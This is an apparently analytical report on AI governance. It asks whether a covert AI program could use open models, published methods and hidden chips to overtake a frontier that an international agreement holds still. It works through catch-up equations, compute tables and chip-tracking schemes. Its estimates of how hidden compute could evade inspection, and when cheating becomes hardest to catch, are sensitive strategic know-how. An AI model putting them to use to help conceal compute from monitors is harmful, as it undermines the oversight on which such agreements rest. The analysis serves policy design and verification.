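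Kimi K3 may be a partial example. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of distilling from Claude, and Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled". K3 nevertheless beat Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since it is unclear how much of K3's ability came from Claude, or from which version, and K3 was still behind overall. But it suggests that a developer can learn from a stronger model and surpass it in some areas. The gains beyond the stronger model would then come from the developer's own data selection and further training. That fits the last step of the parity argument, which attributes any lead to the program's own research, although "research" overstates some of this work, which is fairly routine.

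### The open frontier depends on closed developers

Open models are close to the closed frontier partly because their developers learn from closed models. Anthropic's accusation covered DeepSeek and MiniMax as well as Moonshot. Models also tend to pick up the characteristic words of the models they learn from, and DeepSeek's word choices suggest that it switched at some point from using the output of OpenAI's models to using that of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is not sure how much weight this deserves. A covert program that downloads one of these models gets the distilled ability without having to query a closed model itself and risk being noticed.

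It also means the lag could grow if closed developers withheld their models. This happened briefly in June 2026, when, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, too soon for the restriction to have affected it, and a short interruption is weak evidence of what a permanent one would do.

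By a rough calculation, losing access to closed models would set an open developer back about a year, unless it could buy more chips. This assumes that distilling from closed models cuts the compute the developer needs to a third, and that better methods cut it threefold every year, the rate used in the draft agreement. The true delay could be much shorter, because developers could still distil from the best open models and learn from published papers.

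If closed development stopped altogether, the lag would shrink, because open developers could keep learning from the closed models already on sale while the leaders made no further progress. Once open developers caught up, they would have no stronger models to learn from.

Open releases also depend on a fairly small number of companies, which can change their minds. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta championed open models in 2024 but had moved away from them by early 2026. Amazon, by contrast, released the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Raschka ranks it as the best American open model and about six months behind. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If both the US and China banned open weights, a free-rider would keep the models it had already downloaded,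 but any further progress would have to come from papers, distillation or its own staff.

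## Why does borrowing yield less as a follower catches up?

A follower learns more slowly from a leader as it catches up, because there is less left to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, expresses this as an equation. Gan applies it to two rival countries, but it can also describe a covert program that borrows from open research.

### The equation

Gan treats capability as a single number, which is 0 for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower moves up this scale in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month, which is fixed in the simplest version of the model. Diffusion adds a fixed share, δ, of the gap G between the follower and the leader. So

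follower's speed = a + δG

If δ is 10% a month, a follower 0.5 behind gains 0.05 a month by borrowing, and one 0.1 behind gains only 0.01. A follower that is level or ahead gains nothing by borrowing.

Now suppose the leader stops. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

To find out when it closes, add the constant a/δ to the gap and call the sum H. Then dH/dt = −δH, which means that H shrinks by the same proportion every month. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, H starts at G₀ + a/δ, and the follower draws level when H has fallen to a/δ. The first of these is 1 + δG₀/a times the second, so the time T that the follower needs is

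T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from borrowing to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, borrowing contributes four times as much.

The catch-up time T is always longer than the leader's original lead. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at a + δG₀, so the lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The ratio of T to the lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. If a six-month lead takes twelve months to close, this ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month.

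The table follows that case through the year. It counts progress in months of the leader's earlier pace, so the gap starts at six.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from borrowing | Share borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
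| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. As the parity argument implies, borrowing adds nothing once the follower has caught up, but it still supplies about 3.6 of the 6 months of progress over the year.

If a follower does no research of its own (a = 0), the gap shrinks by 13% a month but never reaches zero. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a similar equation for countries that import AI instead of building it, for example by using a foreign language model over the web. In that equation, the speed of catching up also depends on how open the country is to trade and investment and how well it can absorb what it imports. A covert program may not be very open, since it has to avoid attention.

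### Passing a leader that is still moving

If the leader keeps advancing at a speed v, it adds v to the gap each month while the follower takes away a + δG. The gap stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

G = (v − a)/δ

If v is larger than a, this is positive and the follower stays behind for good. If a is larger than v, it is negative, so the gap passes through zero on the way to that value and the follower overtakes.

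The follower in the table does its own research at 0.2 of the leader's earlier pace. If the leader slows to half its earlier pace instead of stopping, the gap shrinks from six months' worth of progress to about 2.2 months' worth and stays there. Doubling δ would only halve the remaining gap. If the leader slows to a tenth of its earlier pace, the follower's own research is faster than the leader's, and the follower passes the leader after about 16 months.

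So δ affects how closely a follower trails but not whether it eventually gets ahead. This is the formal version of steps 2 and 5 of the parity argument.

In the full version of Gan's model, research goes faster when the researchers have better AI to help them, whether they built that AI or borrowed it. The same computing power yields ten times as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A follower that moves up the scale by borrowing therefore raises its own a, so some of what the model counts as own research results from earlier borrowing.

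### The 81% figure and where it comes from

Gan fits the full model to a follower that is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower's own research also speeds up in this model as it gets more computing power, so the fitted numbers differ a little from those in the simple case. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

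Once ahead, the follower gets nothing from diffusion. Its own research runs at about 0.13 of the pace the leader would manage at full speed with the same capability on the same date. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader could match that pace with 1.7% of its computing power. If the follower advances in secret throughout a 36-month pause, it passes the stationary leader after a year, but the leader starts again at month 36 and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The leader can avoid being passed at all by putting 0.86% of its computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed.

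All of these figures are estimates. The six and twelve months come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ways for the United States to slow its own AI companies. The paper puts the American lead over China at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that catching up would take that long because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. That is a plausible judgment, but it is untested because no country has halted.

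It would be a mistake to quote 81% as evidence that followers mostly borrow, because the figure follows from the judgment that a halted leader would stay in front for twice its raw lead. Anyone who makes that judgment has already assumed that the follower depends heavily on borrowing, and the equation converts the assumption into a percentage. The percentage is also sensitive to the lead. In the simple version, with catch-up still taking twelve months, a four-month lead implies that the follower borrows 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

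The model is more useful for comparing followers. Gan keeps the six-month lag fixed and varies how the follower has been keeping up.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from borrowing | Its own research, relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |

All four followers score the same on a benchmark when the leader stops, but the last one catches up in half the time the first takes and then advances more than five times as fast. How a suspected program reached its current level therefore matters more to a treaty inspector than how far behind it is.

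The model also gives a rough idea of what restricting open research would achieve. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Both help, but even a very large reduction in borrowing buys only about three months. (Gan leaves out what such measures would cost and whether anyone could carry them out.)

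### What economists know about catching up

Gan's equation has a long history in economics. In 1966 Nelson and Phelps proposed that a country's productivity grows partly through its own innovation and partly through adopting what the leading country already uses, and that adoption is faster the further behind the country is. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) show in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* that if each country's rate of innovation stays constant, the country that innovates fastest ends up in the lead and every other country settles at a fixed fraction of its level. For example, a follower that innovates at 1% a year behind a leader at 2%, with a catch-up rate of 4%, settles at 80% of the leader's productivity. From then on it grows at 2% a year, as the leader does, but half of that growth comes from adopting what the leader already uses.

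Historical data give this some support. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, looked at labour productivity in 16 industrialized countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries that started lowest generally grew fastest. The correlation between a country's productivity rank in 1870 and its rank in later growth was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Abramovitz called catching up "self-limiting" because a follower that replaces very old machinery with the best available makes a large leap, but the next replacement brings a smaller one. In 1973–79, after two decades of rapid catching up, the correlation had nearly vanished, at −0.13, though those economies also had many other problems in the 1970s. The sample includes only countries that had become rich by the time the figures were compiled, so it leaves out countries that tried to catch up and failed.

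Benhabib and Spiegel tested two versions of the theory on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. In the first, the countries furthest behind always gain the most from borrowing. In the second, a country can be too far behind to use what the leader knows, so countries a moderate distance behind gain the most. The data fit the second version better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country's adults needed to average about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960 for it to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. A covert AI program run by a capable state would presumably be well above any such threshold. But a small organisation or a state with few AI engineers might not be, and it would then get much less from published papers than the simple equation implies.

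*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) offers a different reason why followers slow down, which is that copying is cheaper than inventing at first, but the cost tends to rise as the follower advances. This might hold for research methods, since a program would take the well-documented ones first and be left with those that depend on unpublished details. It does not hold for open-weight models, because the best one costs about as much to download as a mediocre one, though it needs larger chips and more memory to run.

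In all this work, followers end up trailing the leader or drawing near it. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models a developing country that combines foreign technology with skills built up at home. In the long run, the country either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates. But leading countries do get overtaken. According to figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, cited in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993), output per head in 1700 was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain. By 1820 Britain was ahead, and by 1950 the United States led Britain by a margin similar to the Dutch lead in 1700.

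In their explanation, a new technology becomes available to everyone. The leading country has so much experience with the old technology that the new one looks worse at first, and high wages make the new one unprofitable to try. The lagging country has lower wages and less experience to give up, so it adopts the new technology, improves with practice, and eventually passes the leader. The Dutch, for example, were doing well in shipping and banking and left cotton spinning to the English. For the follower to overtake the leader, the wage gap must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced users, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must have a lot of room to improve.

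This bears on the parity argument because the lagging country invents nothing. It adopts a technology that the leader could also have had, then pulls ahead through practice, which Brezis and colleagues assume does not spread across borders. These conditions fit AI rather badly in normal times. High staff costs don't make leading labs ignore new methods, and the labs run so many experiments that they are well placed to notice a promising one. The conditions fit somewhat better under an agreement, where law-abiding labs might see a promising published method but be forbidden to develop it.

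Secrecy may also help a follower by delaying the leader's response. Brezis and colleagues mention a 1983 model of patent races between firms, by Fudenberg and others, in which a firm can leapfrog the leader because the leader learns of its progress late. A leader that knew sooner would work harder to stay ahead. A covert program's rivals would likewise not know to work harder for as long as the program stayed hidden.

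Abramovitz, too, thought that catching up tends to limit itself but does not have to. A country's ability to use technology depends on its education, firms and institutions, and these can improve as it catches up. If they improve enough, the follower may "forge ahead of even progressive leaders". In Gan's terms, a would then grow until it exceeded v. So economists' work on overtaking and the threshold both imply that a follower needs something of its own to get in front. It is less clear that this has to be research in the ordinary sense.

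### Two programs can be level and know different things

Gan's equation assumes that capability is one number and that borrowing stops when the follower's number equals the leader's. In effect, it assumes that everyone makes the same discoveries in the same order, so a follower who has caught up already knows everything the leader knows.

Real programs can reach the same level by different routes, perhaps one through better training data and another through a more efficient design. Their models would get the same score, but each program could still improve by borrowing what the other did better. A program slightly ahead overall could also keep learning from the field behind it, as leading companies already do.

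The assumption does little harm in Gan's own paper, which is mainly about how long a halted leader stays in front, but it matters a great deal for a covert program that borrows from the open field. Such a program can download the best open model and close the whole gap in a day, rather than closing a tenth of it each month. In the equation, that makes δ very large and the resting gap, (v − a)/δ, practically zero. If the program then makes a discovery and moves ahead, diffusion stops until the open field catches up. The program therefore stays at the open frontier unless it can do more research than the entire open field, which hardly any secret program could.

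In practice, though, a program can keep borrowing after it pulls ahead. Suppose a covert program has built a set of private practice tasks that make a model better at some skill. It downloads GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and trains it on those tasks, which makes its version better than the public one. When Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, the program can download that too and train it on the same tasks. It then has all of the open field's progress since June, plus the improvement from its own work.

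### How large a private lead could become

The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate where that leads. It does not come from any of the works named above.

Let the program take in all open progress as it appears. Let its private findings each month be worth p months of open progress, so that p = 0.2 means about six days' worth. The open field also makes some of the same discoveries independently, and each time it does, the program loses that part of its advantage. Let r be the share of the program's private findings that the field rediscovers each month. The lead L, in months, then changes at the rate

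dL/dt = p − rL

The lead, L, grows until new findings just replace those the field has rediscovered, at L = p/r. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.05, that is four months. With p = 0.02 and the same r, it is 0.4 months, or about twelve days.

| p | r | Lead after one year | Lead after two years | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.8 months | 2.8 months | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 months | 1.0 month | 1 month |
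| 0.2 | 0.01 | 2.3 months | 4.3 months | 20 months |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 5 days | 9 days | 12 days |

Any program with p above zero gets at least slightly ahead of the open frontier, so parity is not a logical limit. In Gan's equation, a follower whose own research runs at a fifth of the leader's pace, with δ at 13%, permanently trails a moving leader by six months. In this illustration, a program with the same relative research effort ends up four months ahead of the open field. The whole difference comes from letting the program borrow everything at once and keep borrowing after it has caught up.

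The lead depends mostly on p, at least for the first year or so. Cutting r from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the lead after a year only from 1.8 months to 2.3, because the program has not yet accumulated much for the field to rediscover. Cutting p to a tenth cuts the lead to a tenth at every date. A program with hardly any research of its own would therefore be effectively at parity, since its lead would be twelve days and published estimates of the lag differ by far more than that.

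The value of r is hard to estimate. If the 130 days between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1 were typical, r would be roughly 0.2. But OpenAI had announced its result, and a covert program would not, so the open field might take longer to match the covert program's findings. On the other hand, the open field is large, and many of its researchers try the same obvious next steps as a secret team would.

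The illustration is probably too generous to the program in other ways. Some private findings would stop working when the open field changed its methods, which has the same effect as rediscovery. If another 5% a month became useless this way, the four-month lead would fall to two. Adapting private work to each new open model also takes staff and chips, and could break the draft treaty's cap on further training. Even a program four months ahead of the open field would be behind the leading companies, because open models trail them by eight to ten months on private tests.

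Step 5 of the parity argument still holds, because any lead the program has comes from its own research. But the conclusion that open work helps such a program least is wrong. At p = 0.2, open work supplies five-sixths of the program's progress when the program starts at the open frontier, and it keeps supplying a month's worth of progress every month after the program moves ahead.

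## Can published methods overtake a frontier that an agreement holds still?

A covert program could also get ahead without discovering anything. An agreement that limits training stops law-abiding developers from running known methods on as many chips as they could afford, but a covert program can ignore the limit. Whether this takes it past the best existing AI depends on how many chips it has hidden and how much computing went into training that AI before the agreement.

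### Three days to break the cap, eight years to match the best model

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a program gets 40% of that speed. Ten thousand H100s, which would cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, then perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day

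The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so this cluster breaks the ban on its third day. Matching the best models takes far longer. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is now larger, at nearly 10^27 calculations, according to a New York Times figure cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

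Some leading models use less compute than that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 500,000 H100s |
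|---|---|---|---|
| The draft agreement's main cap | 10^24 | 3 days | 1.4 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10^24 | 2 weeks | 7 hours |
| Upper limit for most recent Claude models | 10^26 | 9–10 months | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 4 years | 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 8 years | 2 months |

Passing the best existing model is much harder than breaking the treaty limit. A program with 10,000 chips can break the limit in three days but would need most of a decade to pass the best model. With 500,000 chips, the gap between the two shrinks to a couple of months, which is why the size of the hidden cluster matters so much.

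These times are too short in one respect, because they cover only a single run that works the first time and uses methods as good as the original developer's. A program limited to published methods would be less efficient. If those methods were a year behind and needed three times as much computing, GPT-6 Astra's eight years would become 24 and the two months would become six. The program would also need chips for experiments.

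In another respect they are too long, because a program can download the best open model and train it further instead of starting from nothing. In a month, 10,000 chips could add about 10^25 FLOP of training, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took in total. That might well be enough to pass the open frontier, at least in the skills the program trained for, while leaving it far behind the closed frontier.

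### When published methods keep improving

The eight-year figure holds only if published methods stop improving. Suppose instead that they keep cutting the training needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume. A program with 10,000 chips could then wait two years without doing any research of its own, start training with methods nine times as efficient, and match GPT-6 Astra in less than eleven months. It would finish five years earlier than if it had started at once.

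This is a large part of the case for banning research as well as big training runs. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to watch for clusters a third as large each year as the year before, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They worry even more about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline, but a jump that large might come without warning.

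Anthropic's figure suggests that some of these gains already exist inside companies. If a developer can make a leading model with 10^26 FLOP, then 10,000 hidden chips could do the same in under ten months once its methods were published. backslashN concludes that unmonitored computing may become dangerous much sooner than the designers of compute agreements have assumed. This may be right, but much of Anthropic's advantage could lie in its data and practice tasks, which a paper would not include.

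### Plan A and its hidden chips

The AI Futures Project has proposed a different agreement, which lets developers keep adding computing power. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, move almost all AI chips into data centres that both sides can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on capability in steps. They pause around 2035, when AIs are about as good as top human experts, and resume in 2040. A hidden program would therefore spend much of its time trying to catch up with developers who are still advancing the frontier and have vastly more chips.

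The group's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. These estimates assume that China begins a year before the deal and that the United States polices the deal competently. The group thinks an American project could hide a similar amount, but has looked at that case less closely. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. At those shares, 0.5% of the world total would be one in twenty Chinese chips, but fewer than one in a hundred American chips.

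In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, compared with about 200 million in the world. By the table above, 500,000 chips could match GPT-6 Astra in two months, but GPT-6 Astra would be old by then. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued for two more years, the largest runs would use 2.5×10^28 FLOP, and the covert project would need four years to match one.

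Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that the project would need more than a decade to build something decisive, even if it hid 1.5% of the world's chips. The scenario's leading developers are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal stops them, but the group attributes the difference to the hidden project's shortage of chips. About half of the 200 million chips do AI research, which is 200 times what the hidden project has.

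Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. By that rough calculation, a project with 200 times fewer chips would do research 14 times more slowly, so a year's work would take 14 years. The AI Futures Project expects a tenfold increase in computing power to speed up research about fivefold, in which case the same work would take around 40 years. Borrowed research would shorten both times. But if computing power matters much less than either estimate assumes, a small hidden project could be a few years from success.

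One of Plan A's authors nevertheless estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the parties to the deal, or is on track to and so forces them to act. The same author considers collapse the bigger danger, relying on a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or decays badly in its first ten years. The 20% is hard to reconcile with a project that needs more than a decade, unless it mostly reflects doubt about the estimates behind it. All of these numbers are judgements by a small group of forecasters about a world that does not exist yet. They show what the group thinks matters, but they are not precise enough to rely on the difference between 20% and, say, 10% or 35%.

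### Why Plan A would publish the algorithms

Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public, which would seem to help anyone with hidden chips. It considers three arrangements. Under full transparency, anyone can see almost all the code, algorithms and experiments, while the model weights and some of the data stay inside guarded data centres. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work behind a security boundary and only redacted reports come out. The strictest arrangement keeps researchers and auditors on site for long periods and lets almost no information leave.

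| Research transparency | Algorithmic and data progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Minimal | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The arithmetic shows that the first column of percentages in a later post by one of the authors gives the leaked shares, although the column is headed "defended". The post attributes half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute, whose results are stored in the weights. Under full transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%, the total that the post reports, and the other two rows work out the same way. If 67% were the protected share, full transparency would leak only about 22%, and the strictest arrangement would leak the most.

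Even under full transparency, some progress does not leak because it is hard to copy from a published description. It may be a huge set of practice tasks, or a method that works only in very large runs or on particular chips. An estimated 14% of progress leaks even from a sealed site, because a good algorithm is often short enough for a person to remember. The group calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts.

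On these numbers, publishing gives a covert project more than five times as much as secrecy does. The authors still prefer it, because they think bad regulation is a more likely cause of disaster than a hidden project. Governments would have to decide which methods are too dangerous and how fast to raise the ceiling. If research were secret, the only experts who knew enough to advise them would be employees of the companies they were regulating, or a few auditors. With open research, outside scientists could find the mistakes in a company's safety case, and far more people could work on making AI safe. Openness would also make it harder for a company or a government to train hidden loyalties into a model. And companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately. (Critics think the authors overstate this last effect, because being first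 with a new method is worth something even if everybody has it a month later.)

The paper accepts that algorithms will leak, so it favours getting most progress from more chips rather than from new algorithms. A spy can memorize an algorithm but can't steal a data centre. The paper also argues that progress through computing power is safer, because developers could run large, inefficient models that reason in text people can read and check, and would not need smaller models that reason in a form nobody can read.

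Under this plan, a covert program could read about many of the leading developers' methods, but it would not have their models or chips. It would remain well behind them as long as the weights stayed secure. Under the Scher draft, a covert program would find few new papers to read, but its compliant rivals would be training with no more than 10^24 FLOP, and a modest hidden cluster could exceed that in days.

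### Methods that everyone can read and nobody may use

Plan A's openness could let a cheat get ahead using published work alone. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that companies would have to publish the algorithms they found, and an international body would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. The forbidden algorithms would accumulate in public, and a cheat could use them all at once to gain a large advantage almost immediately.

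This is the clearest case of published methods overtaking a frontier that an agreement holds still. The cheat doesn't have to steal or discover anything, only be willing to do what the others have promised not to do. Borrowing also no longer means staying level, as the parity argument assumes, because the open frontier (the best AI that anyone *could* build from published work) would be higher than the best AI that anyone was legally building.

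How much published research would help a small project depends on the methods. Many improvements in AI help mainly in very large training runs, and a project with 500,000 chips might get little from those. But critics of Plan A say some methods might work on open-weight models that people already have. A project could apply such a method to a downloaded model without a large training run of its own. Plan A would guard against this by slowing algorithmic research, so that fewer dangerous methods exist.

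### A pause gives less warning every year

The passage of time also helps the cheat if chips keep accumulating. A follower six months behind that starts cheating on the first day of a pause would take twelve months to catch up, according to Gan's equation, which adds the follower's own research to what it borrows from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan also works out what happens if both countries stop as promised and the follower begins to cheat later.

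The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but each keeps installing chips for its customers. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months, which would double the speed of research at a given capability every year. A follower that begins cheating later therefore has the same capability to start from but more computing power.

| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to reach the frozen frontier |
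|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Suppose inspectors reliably find a secret program within ten months. If the program starts in the first weeks of the pause, the leader has two months to respond before the follower passes the frozen frontier. If it starts a year later, the follower has already passed the frontier when inspectors find it. The follower doesn't need new ideas to do this, because Gan counts training stronger models with more chips as part of a follower's own research.

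Gan also calculates when the two countries would stop being willing to pay for the monitoring they need. Using invented but reasonable-looking values for what each side stands to gain, Gan gets month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay this to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. These dates depend heavily on the invented values, but the finding that catch-up time shrinks depends only on the model of research and would hold for any rate of growth in usable chips.

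Gan's growth rate is a little fast. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that trend continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate. If total capacity doubled every nine months, catch-up time would take roughly eighteen months to fall as far as it does in Gan's first twelve.

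A follower that passes the frozen frontier can still be overtaken. In Gan's analysis, the leader reaches the top of the capability scale first even after a 36-month pause, because it kept adding chips throughout. It then covers in under four months a distance that would have taken eighteen months at the start. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower used it, for example to launch a cyberattack or gain a military advantage, before the leader overtook it.

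But this reassurance holds only if the pause is short. Gan's equations and fitted values imply that an undetected follower would itself reach the top at about month 48, so it would get there before the leader if the pause lasted longer than about 46 months. The pause in Plan A lasts five years. The calculation favors the follower, because it assumes that the follower stays hidden for four years while its chip supply grows as fast as everyone else's.

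### Tracking chips

A hidden program would struggle to meet that last condition. Gan's follower is a whole country using its national stock of chips, while a covert project has only the chips it diverted before the deal, unless it can smuggle more. If the follower's computing power stays at its starting level, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, whether the follower starts in the first month of the pause or the thirtieth. After passing the frontier, it would need another 20 years to reach the top, compared with three if its stock of chips kept growing.

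This is a strong argument for controlling where new chips go. Doing so also looks feasible, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors at the factories could follow each chip to a declared data centre. Existing chips are harder to track, but most are in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, put the share of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare at about 99%. Both figures come from the same group, so neither independently supports the other. Rodriguez and Cox also report that the monitoring equipment would initially cost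 single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies are spending on data centres.

The missing 1% or so is still a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, and the table of training times supports this when the frontier stands still. In two months, half a million hidden chips can match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, however many chips everyone else owns. Scher and colleagues therefore want to locate existing chips as well as new ones, and do not trust states to declare them voluntarily. If hidden chips wear out after about five years, as some critics of Plan A expect, tracking replacements would also limit how long the project could run.

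### Stopping their growth

Stopping the growth of chips altogether is more contentious. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calls this "dry tinder". By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times the computing power makes research five times as fast. At that rate, a burst of AI-driven progress that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and in about a day if it collapsed in 2040. Even without hidden chips, a government that secretly turned its declared data centres to forbidden research might then win before inspectors agreed on what they had seen.

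Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where their owners could not defend them, so that the chips would not survive if the agreement broke down. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. If it destroyed a cheating country's data centres, it would lose its own, and very probably the factories and much of the economy that had come to rely on them.

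Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first instead, and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. A government that changed its mind could build more data centres later, but persuading anyone to demolish existing ones would be very difficult. The drawback is that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. To limit this, Forethought suggests tightening security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on approved developers' special hardware. If those measures failed, a hidden program could use the algorithmic progress that the plan allows.

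A freeze would also give any hidden cluster a greater relative advantage. In Plan A, 500,000 chips start as 0.25% of the world's supply and shrink to a few thousandths of one percent by 2033. If nobody else may add chips, they stay at 0.25%, and if governments dismantle most of the world's AI chips, they could become one of the largest clusters left. Kokotajlo similarly argues that even 100,000 hidden chips, which would give little advantage in Plan A, might give one in a world that had given up advanced computing. Supporters of dismantling the supply chain reply that a clever AI in such a world would have very little to work with. There would be no giant data centres to take over or robot factories to direct, and the AI's owners would have to build both where satellites could see them.

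## Can a secret program do the research that nobody has published?

To stay ahead of the open frontier, a covert program has to discover some things for itself. It needs data, chips for experiments, and people or AI models that can come up with ideas worth testing. Chips are less of an obstacle than they might seem, because researchers used very little hardware to develop many of the methods in leading open models.

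### What experiments cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their direct predecessors. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. For each improvement, Barnett added up the computing used for every model trained in the original paper and noted the hardware. Because the catalogue starts from finished models, it leaves out widely cited ideas that these developers never adopted.

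About half of the improvements needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, around 10^21 FLOP. The draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them. A small team could therefore have done about half of this research on legal, unmonitored hardware, breaking only the ban on the research itself.

The transformer was one of the advances that took little compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4×10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips of the time. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish them in about three and a half hours.

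A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computing in total, typically because the new method gives mathematically the same result as the old one and researchers only have to check that it runs faster. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, needed hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

New ideas are taking more computing to develop. The total used per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took almost none. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A covert program with 10,000 H100s could do that much computing in three days. Even if every idea took that much and nine out of ten (an invented figure) failed, the program would have about one success a month.

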